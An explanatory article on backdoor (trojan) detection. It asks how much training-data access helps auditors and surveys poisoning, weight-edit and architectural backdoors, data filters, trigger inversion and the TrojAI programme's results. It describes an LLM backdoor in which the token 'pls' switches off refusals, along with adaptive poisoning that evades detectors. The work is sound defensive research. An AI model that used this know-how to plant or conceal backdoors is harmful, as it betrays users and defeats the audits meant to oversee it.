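# How much does training data access help in finding hidden backdoors in models?

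## What a backdoor is and what an auditor may be given

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a small pattern in an image, a style of writing or a topic. Early research studied image classifiers, where a small visual mark could make a model mislabel a stop sign, but the same kind of attack now works on large language models. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger. An auditor therefore needs another way to find the backdoor, and an obvious option is to examine the model's training data. How much that data helps depends on how the backdoor got into the model and on what else the auditor has.

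For example, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned public chat models, training them further on a small set of new examples, so that the token "pls" switched off their refusals. When a user asks how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, the model replies that it cannot assist with fraudulent requests, but it starts to give advice if the same question ends in "pls". In the training data, harmful requests with "pls" had compliant answers, harmful requests without it had refusals, and ordinary instructions had ordinary answers. The examples with "pls" are poisoned, meaning that an attacker inserts or alters them to teach the backdoor. The refusals also help the attacker by tying the change to the trigger. Without them, the model might learn to comply with every harmful request, which a routine safety test would expose.

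Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a rule with two branches. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = t(y | x) if x contains T, and b(y | x) if it does not.

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each possible output, b is its baseline behaviour, and t is the target behaviour that the attacker wants when the trigger appears. In the "pls" example, b gives most of the probability to refusals and t gives most of it to compliance. Both are distributions, so a trigger may only make some outputs more likely. For example, a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code more often has no fixed sentence for an auditor to look for. "Contains T" is also meant loosely, because T can be a property of the input. Two of the triggers that Hughes and colleagues planted are a prompt in Gen-Z slang and any discussion of a certain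 famous person, and no search for a fixed string will match either.

### Three routes into a model

Most published attacks use poisoned data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, notes that data can be poisoned during pretraining, when a language model learns from a huge collection of text, or later, when developers tune it to follow instructions. The report mentions attacks that succeeded with 0.005% of the data poisoned, or one example in 20,000. Such an attacker may not need access to the model, because it can be enough to place examples where the developer will collect them.

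An attacker with access to a model's parameters can insert a backdoor by editing them directly, without altering the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an edit to fewer than ten neurons that backdoors an AI agent. The technique needs no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

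The remaining route is the architecture, the fixed layout of computations that the parameters fill in. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of backdoor and showed that it can survive complete retraining. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a controlled comparison in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean images. The architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs, while an ordinary one fell below 2%. Reese and colleagues regard such tampering as fairly easy to catch, because a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design. That is plausible for a well-known architecture, but in a user study the survey also cites, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted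 component.

Poisoning is the only one of these routes that leaves examples to find, and the auditor needs the data the developer actually used to find them. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned part. Access to the data should therefore help most when an outsider has slipped examples into an honest developer's dataset. It helps much less when the model's supplier is the attacker and also supplies the data, unless the auditor can check that the model was trained on that data.

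### What the auditor holds

Writers on AI auditing usually sort access into a few broad classes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (the whole model, including its weights) and "outside-the-box" access (documentation, source code and training data). Access to the weights and access to the training data are separate in this scheme, so an auditor can have either without the other. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box auditors typically see the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but not the training data.

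Evaluators may be given only limited information about training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out a minimum level of access for outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice. Its entry for training data lists items such as excluded sources, dual-use topics and the domains that safety training covered, none of which an evaluator can search for a trigger.

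For backdoor detection, training data access means that the auditor can read and search the training examples. Weight access means that the auditor has the model's parameters and can inspect its internal activity, but doesn't have the data. Query access means that the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Detection methods also differ in smaller assumptions, so a useful list of access types has to be longer.

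| What the auditor holds | What it makes possible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The full training set | Searching every example; retraining without the suspect ones | Backdoors from weight edits or architecture |
| The data of the last training stage only | The same search over the fine-tuning examples | Poison from earlier stages |
| A few clean samples | Measuring normal behaviour; trying candidate triggers on realistic inputs | Any direct view of the poison |
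| A reference model: a related model, known or assumed to be clean | Comparing weights or outputs to see what changed | Any backdoor that both models share |
| A labelled collection of clean and backdoored models | Training a detector on known cases | Backdoors unlike those in the collection |
| The weights | Inspecting internal activity; computing gradients; fine-tuning | The examples behind a behaviour |
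| Output probabilities | Seeing small shifts that a single answer would hide | Internal activity |
| Text output only | Testing inputs one at a time | Shifts too small to change the answer |
| Knowledge of the behaviour to look for | Giving a search its goal | Behaviours that nobody suspected |

A method that needs "no training data" does without the first two rows, but very often relies on another. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) acknowledge this in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. Their detector takes each pair of image classes and looks for the smallest change to the pixels that moves most images of one class into the other. A backdoored pair should need an unusually small change. The search uses clean, labelled images from every class, which the auditor has to find. The method Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Model X-ray*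 needs much less from the model, only its predicted labels, but it also starts from a small clean set that covers all classes. They say that most detectors of trained models depend on such a set.

TrojAI largely left the search for poisoned data outside its scope, because many organisations take models from third parties and never see the data. It did provide a labelled collection of clean and backdoored models, which Xiang and colleagues called unrealistic. Its first round released 1,000 models for teams to develop their detectors on. Later rounds released far fewer, in some cases one clean model and one backdoored one. A reference model can be just as valuable as such a collection. Reese and colleagues write that detection becomes significantly easier when all the models in a test descend from one public model, since the auditor can examine how a model differs from that source.

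Language-model scanners make fewer assumptions, though they reintroduce some at a late step. Bullwinkel and colleagues require only the model files and no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Yet to reach a verdict they use one score for backdoors with a fixed output and another, a count of security flaws, for backdoors that produce insecure code, so somebody has to choose which score to use. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and knows the worrying behaviour, but has no training data or reference model. In their most successful search, however, the pool of about 24,000 candidate words included the planted trigger, and the search tried each candidate in the position the trigger had occupied in training. A real auditor would not know whether the pool contained the trigger or where to put each candidate.

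### Four questions and how to score the answers

An audit for backdoors can try to find out whether the model has one, what the target behaviour is, what the trigger is, and which training examples caused it. Xiang and colleagues separate these questions for image classifiers. Without the training set, they try to determine whether an attack took place, which classes it involves and roughly what the trigger pattern looks like. Identifying the poisoned examples is a task for a defender who has the training set.

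An auditor may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others. A statistic of the weights may mark a model as suspicious without giving any hint of the trigger. An input that produces bad behaviour may not be a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues describe how detectors in TrojAI kept raising false alarms over ordinary classification errors, and how hard it is to tell a planted trigger from an adversarial example, an input crafted after training to exploit a weakness that nobody planted. An auditor may also find poisoned examples in the training set of a model that never learned the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues tried to make models answer in a hostile tone in response to a trigger, even their strongest variant worked on only 5% of triggered prompts in one 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 83% in the smallest model they used.

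Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. They don't measure how well any detector works. Interpreting them also requires the rate of the same behaviour when the trigger is absent. In the refusal experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized public model, the strongest backdoor produced compliance on 82% of triggered prompts, but the same model also complied with 23% of harmful prompts that had no trigger.

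The two basic measures of a detector are its detection rate, the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Bullwinkel and colleagues' detector flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and none of 13 clean models. Its false positive rate is still quite uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flags one clean model in five would flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. The false positive rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in a thousand on a public repository had a backdoor, a scanner with a detection rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag about 57 clean models for every backdoored model it flagged.

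The false positive rate can also mean the share of clean training examples that a filter wrongly flags, and a 1% rate in this sense is not equivalent to a 1% rate over models. In a set of a million examples with 50 poisoned ones, it leaves the auditor about 10,000 clean examples to read. Whether that is tolerable depends on who reads them.

Many studies report a single number, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. TrojAI adopted the AUC as its main measure after an earlier measure had led teams to spend much of their effort on adjusting the confidence of their predictions. The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at low false positive rates. A detector that scores half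 of the backdoored models above every clean one and ranks the remaining models at random has an AUC of 0.75, and it finds half the backdoors without a false alarm. A detector that scores a quarter of the clean models above every backdoored one and the other clean models below them all also has an AUC of 0.75, but it finds nothing until the auditor accepts a false positive rate of 25%.

To measure what training data adds, one group of auditors would examine a set of clean and backdoored models with the data, and another would examine the same models without it, with everything else in the table held equal. Both groups would have the same false positive rate, measured over models, which is possible when the auditor can choose the detection threshold, as in the method of Xiang and colleagues. The value of access is the difference in how many backdoors the groups find and, measured separately,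 in how often they name the behaviour and the trigger. Comparing a data filter from one paper with a weight scanner from another is a poor substitute, because the models, attacks and unstated assumptions all differ. Casper and colleagues argue for a related reason that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had. The experiment should also include an adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and designs the backdoor to evade it, because an attacker who expects a search of the data will write different poisoned data than one who expects a scan of the weights.

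## Finding poisoned images when the training set is available

Researchers first worked on this problem with image classifiers. In 2018 two groups published methods for picking poisoned images out of a training set. Both assumed the situation most favourable to the auditor, in which an outsider has poisoned an honest developer's data and the developer still has every image and the trained classifier. The auditor needs access to both the training data and the weights, because the methods examine how the trained network responds to each training image. The pixels alone are much less useful. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups. They placed only 58.6% correctly when they used the raw images, but almost 100% when they used the network's internal activity.

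### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker puts a small mark on some photographs of planes and labels them as birds. The network can fit those labels only by relying on the mark, so it learns a strong internal signal for it, and among the "birds" only the poisoned images carry that signal. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for such a signal in one class at a time:

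1. Train the network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. For every image with a given label, record its features, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces.
3. Average the features over the class and subtract the average from each image's features. This is called centring.
4. Find the direction in which the centred features vary most.
5. Project each image onto that direction and square the result. For image x with features R(x), class average R̄ and direction v, the score is ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
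6. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the auditor thinks possible. Do the same for the other classes and retrain from scratch.

In an invented example, ten images are labeled "bird", and each has only two features. Eight of the images are clean, and two are poisoned images of planes. The average of all ten feature vectors is (2, 3).

| Images | Features | After centring | Score |
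|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean | (1 or 3, 0) | (±1, −3) | 9 |
| Four clean | (1 or 3, 2) | (±1, −1) | 1 |
| Two poisoned | (1 or 3, 11) | (±1, 8) | 64 |

The two features vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with 16.8, so the direction of greatest variance is the second feature alone. An auditor who allows for two poisoned images removes the three images with the highest scores, which are the two planes and one real bird.

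Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The scores separate the groups almost completely if

(distance between the two group averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

In the invented class, the squared distance is 100, and the condition requires at least 30. The required distance grows as poison becomes rarer, to about 11 standard deviations when poison makes up 5% of the class and about 24 when it makes up 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still find poison that does not meet it.

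The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, and the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In the main experiments, one round of removal left between 0 and 57 of them. In the worst case, with birds as the target class and 250 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 74% of triggered images before the removal and 2% after retraining, close to the 1.2% that a clean network misclassifies as birds. The method still worked when the target class was a mixture of cats and dogs, which might have hidden the signal.

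These results are good for a developer who wants a clean model but less useful for an auditor who wants to know whether anyone attacked it, because the algorithm removes images from every class whether or not any are poisoned. With an allowance of 250, it discards 375 images from each of ten classes, so even a run that catches every poisoned image throws out about 7% of the clean ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) was still worried after the authors' reply that they had not tested whether harmless outliers could fool the algorithm. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still describes a version of the score for federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

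### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues start from a similar idea, that a network gives a real speed-limit sign and a poisoned stop sign the same label for different reasons, and that the difference should show in its activity. They train the network on the suspect data, record the activity of the last hidden layer for each image and group the records by label. They then compress each record to ten numbers and split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one and moves the centres, repeating the last two steps until the centres settle.

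In the invented class above, the centres settle at (2, 1) and (2, 11), with all the birds around the first and both planes around the second. But k-means always produces two clusters, so without the planes it would divide the eight birds into two groups of four. The auditor needs a further test to decide whether a cluster is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues tried three.

The simplest way to tell whether a class is poisoned is to compare the sizes of its two clusters. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a poisoned class split into a large cluster and a small one. Another way is to compute the silhouette score, which measures how much closer images are to their own cluster than to the other. In the invented class, the score is about 0.80 with the planes and 0.45 without them. Scores on real data were much lower and closer together, and one class of road signs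 scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

The most reliable test was to retrain the network without a cluster and then use it to classify the images left out. The new network should classify most real birds as birds, but should recognize poisoned planes labeled "bird" as planes. Chen and colleagues divide the number of images in the cluster that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label, and treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison. Across ten classes, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

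Chen and colleagues tested their clustering method on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, with poison making up between 10% and 33% of the target class. In the main tests, it separated poisoned from clean examples with at least 99.97% accuracy. An auditor can also inspect the clusters to find the trigger. A mosaic of images from one small cluster labelled "speed limits" showed stop signs with a sticky note on them. In the film reviews, the most prominent words in the small cluster included the made-up signature used as the trigger. Access to the training data therefore let the auditor identify the target class, the trigger and the poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", although they called for more work on the question.

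### When poisoned and clean images do not separate

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean images of the target class form separate groups in a backdoored network's feature space, which later researchers call the latent separability assumption. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption on CIFAR-10. The tests included two newer methods from the same family, SCAn and SPECTRE. SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which outliers distort less than ordinary ones. Each attack used 150 poisoned images that carried the target label, or 0.3% of the training set.

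| Method | Poison removed, six ordinary attacks | Poison removed, two adaptive attacks | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 10–13% | 4.2–4.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0–4.9% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 0–7% | 0.2–0.5% |

The 2018 methods performed poorly even against ordinary attacks. Activation clustering removed nothing in two of the six, probably in part because 150 poisoned images are only about 3% of a class, well below the rates Chen and colleagues had used. SPECTRE did far better with the same data and access. It removed nearly all the poisoned images along with roughly 100 clean ones, so an auditor checking the removed images would have about 250 to inspect.

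Qi and colleagues designed the last two attacks to be adaptive, keeping the features of poisoned images close to those of clean ones. The attacker controlled only the poisoned data. Even with the poisoned images available for inspection, SPECTRE removed only 6.9% of them in one attack and none in the other. After the developer retrained on the filtered data, the backdoors still worked on 69% and 95% of triggered images.

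However, one of the adaptive attacks was less effective than the ordinary attack it was based on, working on 76.5% of triggered images before any defence, compared with 89%. Both became much easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000. Using fewer poisoned images was not enough by itself to evade detection, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisoned images from an ordinary attack that used only 50. Although the adaptive attacks defeated these four methods, the researchers could still see a difference in feature space between poisoned and clean images when they used their own knowledge of which were poisoned.

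The same experiments included a run with no poison. SCAn and activation clustering correctly removed nothing, but spectral signatures removed 15% of the images and SPECTRE removed 1.5%. SPECTRE's removals are therefore not evidence that poison exists, although it is very good at locating ordinary poison once an auditor suspects it.

### A trigger is also a feature

Detectors can rely on assumptions other than separability, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that they need some assumption of this kind. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large public image collection, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the modified dataset was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a photograph of something else. The hat works as a trigger, even though every poisoned image is a fairly plausible, correctly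 labelled picture of a cat.

Triggers also exist in data that nobody has altered. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work which found that antlers push CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer". Without further assumptions, a detector has no grounds for flagging a planted trigger such as a hat but not a natural one such as antlers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports running activation clustering on images with triggers found in normally trained classifiers. Their silhouette scores overlapped with those of clean images, and many clean sets scored higher.

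Methods that catch backdoors rely on assumptions that an attacker can try to violate. Some assume that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the classifier on clean images, which can fail when the attacker keeps the correct labels. Still others guarantee protection if every useful natural feature occurs in more examples than the attacker can poison. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic because many features that matter for accuracy are rare.

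This argument is about what an algorithm can infer without outside knowledge, and an auditor usually has some. The label "speed limit" on a stop sign is wrong regardless of the dataset's statistics, and clustering can group such images for a person to review. The hat images are harder because their labels are right. They are a backdoor because somebody planted them on purpose, and to establish that, an auditor would need to know where the images came from as well as what they contain.

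Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a given feature, let g(k) be the network's average output on images with that feature when exactly k training images contain it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or the effect of one more example. An attacker cannot easily avoid this assumption, because a backdoor that works must at some point change the output sharply as poison is added. To estimate the strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 in each of eight attack settings. They then looked for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another, removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one setting) and retrained.

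Without a defence, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images, depending on the attack. With the new method, they correctly classified at least 83% in all eight settings. Spectral signatures reached 82% in three settings, and activation clustering did so in one. However, the new method requires an extremely large amount of computation and discards many clean images. When 1.5% of the data is poisoned, removing 10% discards at least 4,250 clean images. The method's assumption that the trigger stands out also failed at first in a setting with 5% poison. Half of the poisoned images were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding more changed nothing and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers had to use smaller subsets of the data to make the trigger stand out again.

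### Subtle triggers and the trained classifier

Xiang and colleagues had found in earlier studies that triggers too faint for people to notice could also evade both 2018 methods. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that the features of poisoned and clean images do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, and gives a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as an example. However, Tran and colleagues removed most of the poison in their own single-pixel attacks. When Qi and colleagues tested an attack with invisible triggers, activation clustering removed none of the poison, but SPECTRE removed all of it. At least some of these failures were therefore due to the early methods rather than a lack of evidence in the data.

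Xiang and colleagues turned to the trained classifier, using the search for unusually small pixel changes described earlier, a form of trigger inversion. They tested it on 75 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers and 25 clean ones. The triggers were either four slightly altered pixels or a faint chessboard over the whole image, and each attack used 900 or 1,000 poisoned images. The auditor had only the classifier and 100 clean images per class, not the training data.

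The main version of the detector found 92% of the classifiers in each of two attacked groups and 100% in the third. No version flagged a clean classifier at the default threshold, but with only 25 clean classifiers, the false positive rate could still be about 10%. A detection counted as correct only if the detector also identified a pair of classes that was part of the attack. The detector could also recover a recognisable chessboard. With only ten clean images per class, it still found more than 80% of the classifiers backdoored with the four-pixel trigger.

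Like the data filters, this method depends on assumptions about the attacker. It is designed for a faint trigger and a single target class, and Xiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence. Detecting a trigger that is a visible object, such as a pair of glasses, needs a different method. Neural Cleanse, an earlier detector that searches for a small patch, assumes that the trigger works on images from every other class. In its default form, it detected all the classifiers with that kind of backdoor, but only 36% and 16% in the two groups where the attacker had poisoned images from a single class. It also flagged 4 of the 25 clean classifiers.

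*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) found the same weakness in several defences that do not use the training set. A defence counted as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20%, and none succeeded against every attack. Neural Cleanse succeeded against three kinds of attack, but for two of them only after the researchers gave it the target class.

### Both approaches on the same attacks

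Results for the same method can differ sharply between papers. SPECTRE removed all the poisoned images when Qi and colleagues tested it on an attack with a visible patch. When Khaddaj and colleagues tested it on the same general type of attack, with 1.5% of the data poisoned, the retrained network classified 20.2% of triggered images correctly, compared with 19.9% with no defence. The two groups used different networks and different amounts of poison, and either difference could explain the gap.

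*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) runs attacks and defences in a common codebase, covering 11,492 combinations and poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. The defences include filters for the training data, such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, and methods that repair a trained classifier with a small set of clean images. The main measure is how often the attack still works after the defence, so the benchmark tests backdoor removal and doesn't provide detection rates or false positive rates over models.

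After filtering, attack success mostly rose with the poison rate because the filters missed more poisoned images. A filter can remove a large share of the poisoned images and still fail to prevent a backdoor. If it removes 90% of 500 poisoned images, 50 remain, and Qi and colleagues found that 50 images with a blended pattern were enough to make a backdoor work 70% of the time.

For four repair methods that retrain the classifier on clean images, including the repair step of Neural Cleanse, attack success after the repair first rose and then fell sharply as the poison rate grew. Wu and colleagues examined one attack to find out why. At a poison rate of 5%, the backdoored classifier already got 99% of the clean images right, so further training on them hardly changed it. At 10%, it got 92% right, and the same training changed it much more. Two other repair methods did relatively well at all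 five poison rates, except against a few attacks. These two had access only to the classifier and some clean images, so full access to the training set did not guarantee a better outcome.

Access to the training set has also helped a great deal in some cases. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) describes a method for training on poisoned data. Networks tend to learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, so the method isolates the images that the network fits best early on and later makes the network unlearn them. Against two attacks, a leading repair method left the backdoor working on 59% and 35% of triggered images, while the new method brought both below 10%. These are the developers' own figures, and even in their tests the repair method did better against a blended pattern on CIFAR-10.

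Wu and colleagues later found that the early isolation step can fail completely. They used it to isolate 500 images in a test against an attack that keeps the correct labels. At a poison rate of 10%, all 500 were poisoned, but at 5% none were. They also found that networks learned images with a small patch more slowly than clean images, probably because the random cropping and flipping used in training disturbed the patch.

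## The TrojAI programme: detection without training data

An auditor who has a trained model but not its data must look for the backdoor in the model itself. TrojAI tested methods for this in rounds from 2020 to 2024. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid four teams to build detectors. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other institutes trained the models and scored the detectors. Reese and colleagues collected the results in the programme's final report.

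IARPA focused on finished models because users of third-party models seldom see the training data. Reese and colleagues add that an organisation that trains its own model may be in a similar position, since nobody can check every example in a dataset collected from the web.

### How the test rounds worked

Each round covered one kind of task. The programme began with image classifiers and moved on to text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models. The test team trained 19,264 models across all rounds, about half of them backdoored. The smallest had a few small layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

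The test team divided each round's models into a training set, a test set and usually a holdout set. Entrants received the training set, with labels that identified the backdoored models. NIST kept the other sets on its own machines, an arrangement it called sequestered evaluation. Entrants submitted their detectors in software containers to NIST, which ran them on the test models without a network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Each entrant could submit about every 12 hours, and so could in principle tune a detector to the test set by trial and error. NIST could use the holdout set to check for this.

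The hidden test set also prevented people from solving the problem by hand. IARPA wanted automatic detectors, and a researcher who could experiment with a suspicious model might find clues the software had missed. The scores therefore measure what a program can do unaided, and a human auditor with the same access and enough time might do better.

The triggers in the image rounds were more varied than those in most earlier studies. Many were coloured polygons on a road sign, but some were filters that changed the colours of the whole picture. A trigger might work only on one class of sign, in one part of the image or in one colour. A model could contain up to four triggers. To teach a model that a trigger applied to a single class, the test team also put the polygon on other signs and left their labels correct.

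### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion, one of the two main approaches in TrojAI, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's responses. The first method of this kind for image classifiers, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, was Neural Cleanse, the detector that missed most single-class attacks in the tests by Xiang and colleagues. For each class t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

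average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ‖m‖₁.

Here x is a clean image, f is the classifier, and L is a loss that falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the altered image belongs to class t. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how much of the pattern replaces the image there. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of those values, or roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets the penalty for covering more. The search is therefore for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign every image to class t.

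*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the backdoor as a shortcut to the target class, so the mask for that class should be unusually small. After finding a mask for every class, Neural Cleanse checks for this by computing an anomaly index:

index = (median mask size − mask size for class t) / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 20, 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110 pixels. The median is 99 and the MAD is 6, so the class with the 20-pixel mask has an index of about 8.9, and the class with the next-smallest mask has an index of 1.0. Neural Cleanse flags a model if any index exceeds 2. Because the test is relative, it would still flag the model if the smallest mask covered 80 pixels, which would give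 an index of 2.1.

The search needs some clean images and the model's weights, which provide the gradients for adjusting the mask. A variant called DeepInspect needs no clean images because it first reconstructs training data from the model. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), DeepInspect appears to detect backdoors less well than Neural Cleanse because it relies on reconstructed data. The review also notes that Neural Cleanse becomes less effective as triggers get larger.

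TrojAI's conditional triggers made the search much longer. If a trigger works on only one class of sign, the auditor has to search each pair of source and target classes, and 100 classes form 9,900 ordered pairs. The K-Arm method saves time by working on one candidate at a time and favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that search every candidate to the end. In one TrojAI model, the mask for the true target class remained larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation, so dropping the largest masks early would have discarded the true target.

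Object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, were harder still to scan. Round 10 allowed scanners 10 minutes per model, but existing ones, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average. One of the TrojAI teams developed ODSCAN, which picks out the most suspicious pairs of classes and then searches only for polygons near the objects. It finished in a few hundred seconds per model and averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models from two rounds, compared with 61% for scanners the team had adapted from image classification. Searching only for polygons was sensible for these rounds but would not suit an auditor who had no idea what the trigger looked like.

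Text requires another change, because an optimiser cannot alter a word slightly, as it can a pixel. PICCOLO, from the same group of researchers, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts these to cause a wrong answer. It flags a model that reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words, so it does not have to reconstruct the whole trigger. On 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, it had an AUC of around 0.9.

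### Reading the weights

The alternative was weight analysis, which judges a model from its parameters without running it on any input. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that in one TrojAI round, the average size of a model's weights was no better than guessing at identifying backdoored models, even though a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights contained some evidence of backdoors.

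Their own detector learns what to look for from labelled models with the same architecture. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of the shared reference model, if there is one.
2. Divide the weights in each block, such as one layer, by their standard deviation.
3. Train a simple classifier on each block and keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored models.
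4. Within those blocks, keep the 1,000 individual weights that best separate the models on their own, meaning those with an AUC furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the remaining weights, giving each model the score 1/(1 + e^−(w·T + b)).

In the last step, T is the list of the model's 1,000 selected weights, and the detector learns the numbers w and b. Geometrically, the detector searches for a flat surface that separates clean models from backdoored ones.

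This works only if the same position in two models has a similar meaning. That is mostly true of models fine-tuned from a common source, but not of models trained from random starting weights. The units in a hidden layer can change places without affecting what the network computes, so one training run may put a feature in the first unit and another may put it in the fortieth. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the weights in each block by size, so that two layers with the weights (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) look identical. Sorting discards the positions but keeps the values, including any unusually large or small ones.

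A simpler technique uses only the last layer of an image classifier. If a trigger sends every image to one class, the classifier has to assign a much wider range of features to that class than to the others, and the weights leading to that class tend to have a larger sum. A standard outlier test can detect the larger sum without labelled models. But the normal variation in these sums depends on the architecture and dataset, so Reese and colleagues suggest using a labelled collection of models to set the threshold.

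Weight analysis is generally fast because the slow step, training the detector on the labelled models, happens only once. However, it provides much less evidence than inversion. An auditor gets a score but no trigger to try on the model and no description of the target behaviour, so it is hard to confirm a suspicion or explain it to the supplier.

### Scores by task and model size

The table compares AUCs from rounds 10 to 18. The second column is for the basic detector of Huster and colleagues, and the third is for a classifier that another team trained on summary statistics of the weights, such as means, extremes and eigenvalues. The last column gives the best score that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion. A dash means they list none for that round.

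| Round and task | Linear weight classifier | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, road-sign classification | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| 12, malware in PDF files | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
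| 16, game-playing agents, varied settings | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware in Android apps | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18, malicious network traffic | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |

In the first nine rounds, which covered image classification and text, the best inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.95. These are good for detectors without training data, and no single approach dominated. Weight analysis clearly won round 11, while inversion won round 13 by a wide margin. The training and test models in round 13 had different distributions and triggers, and the linear classifier did little better than guessing. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that only one competing technique had an AUC above 0.8, and that it used a form of inversion.

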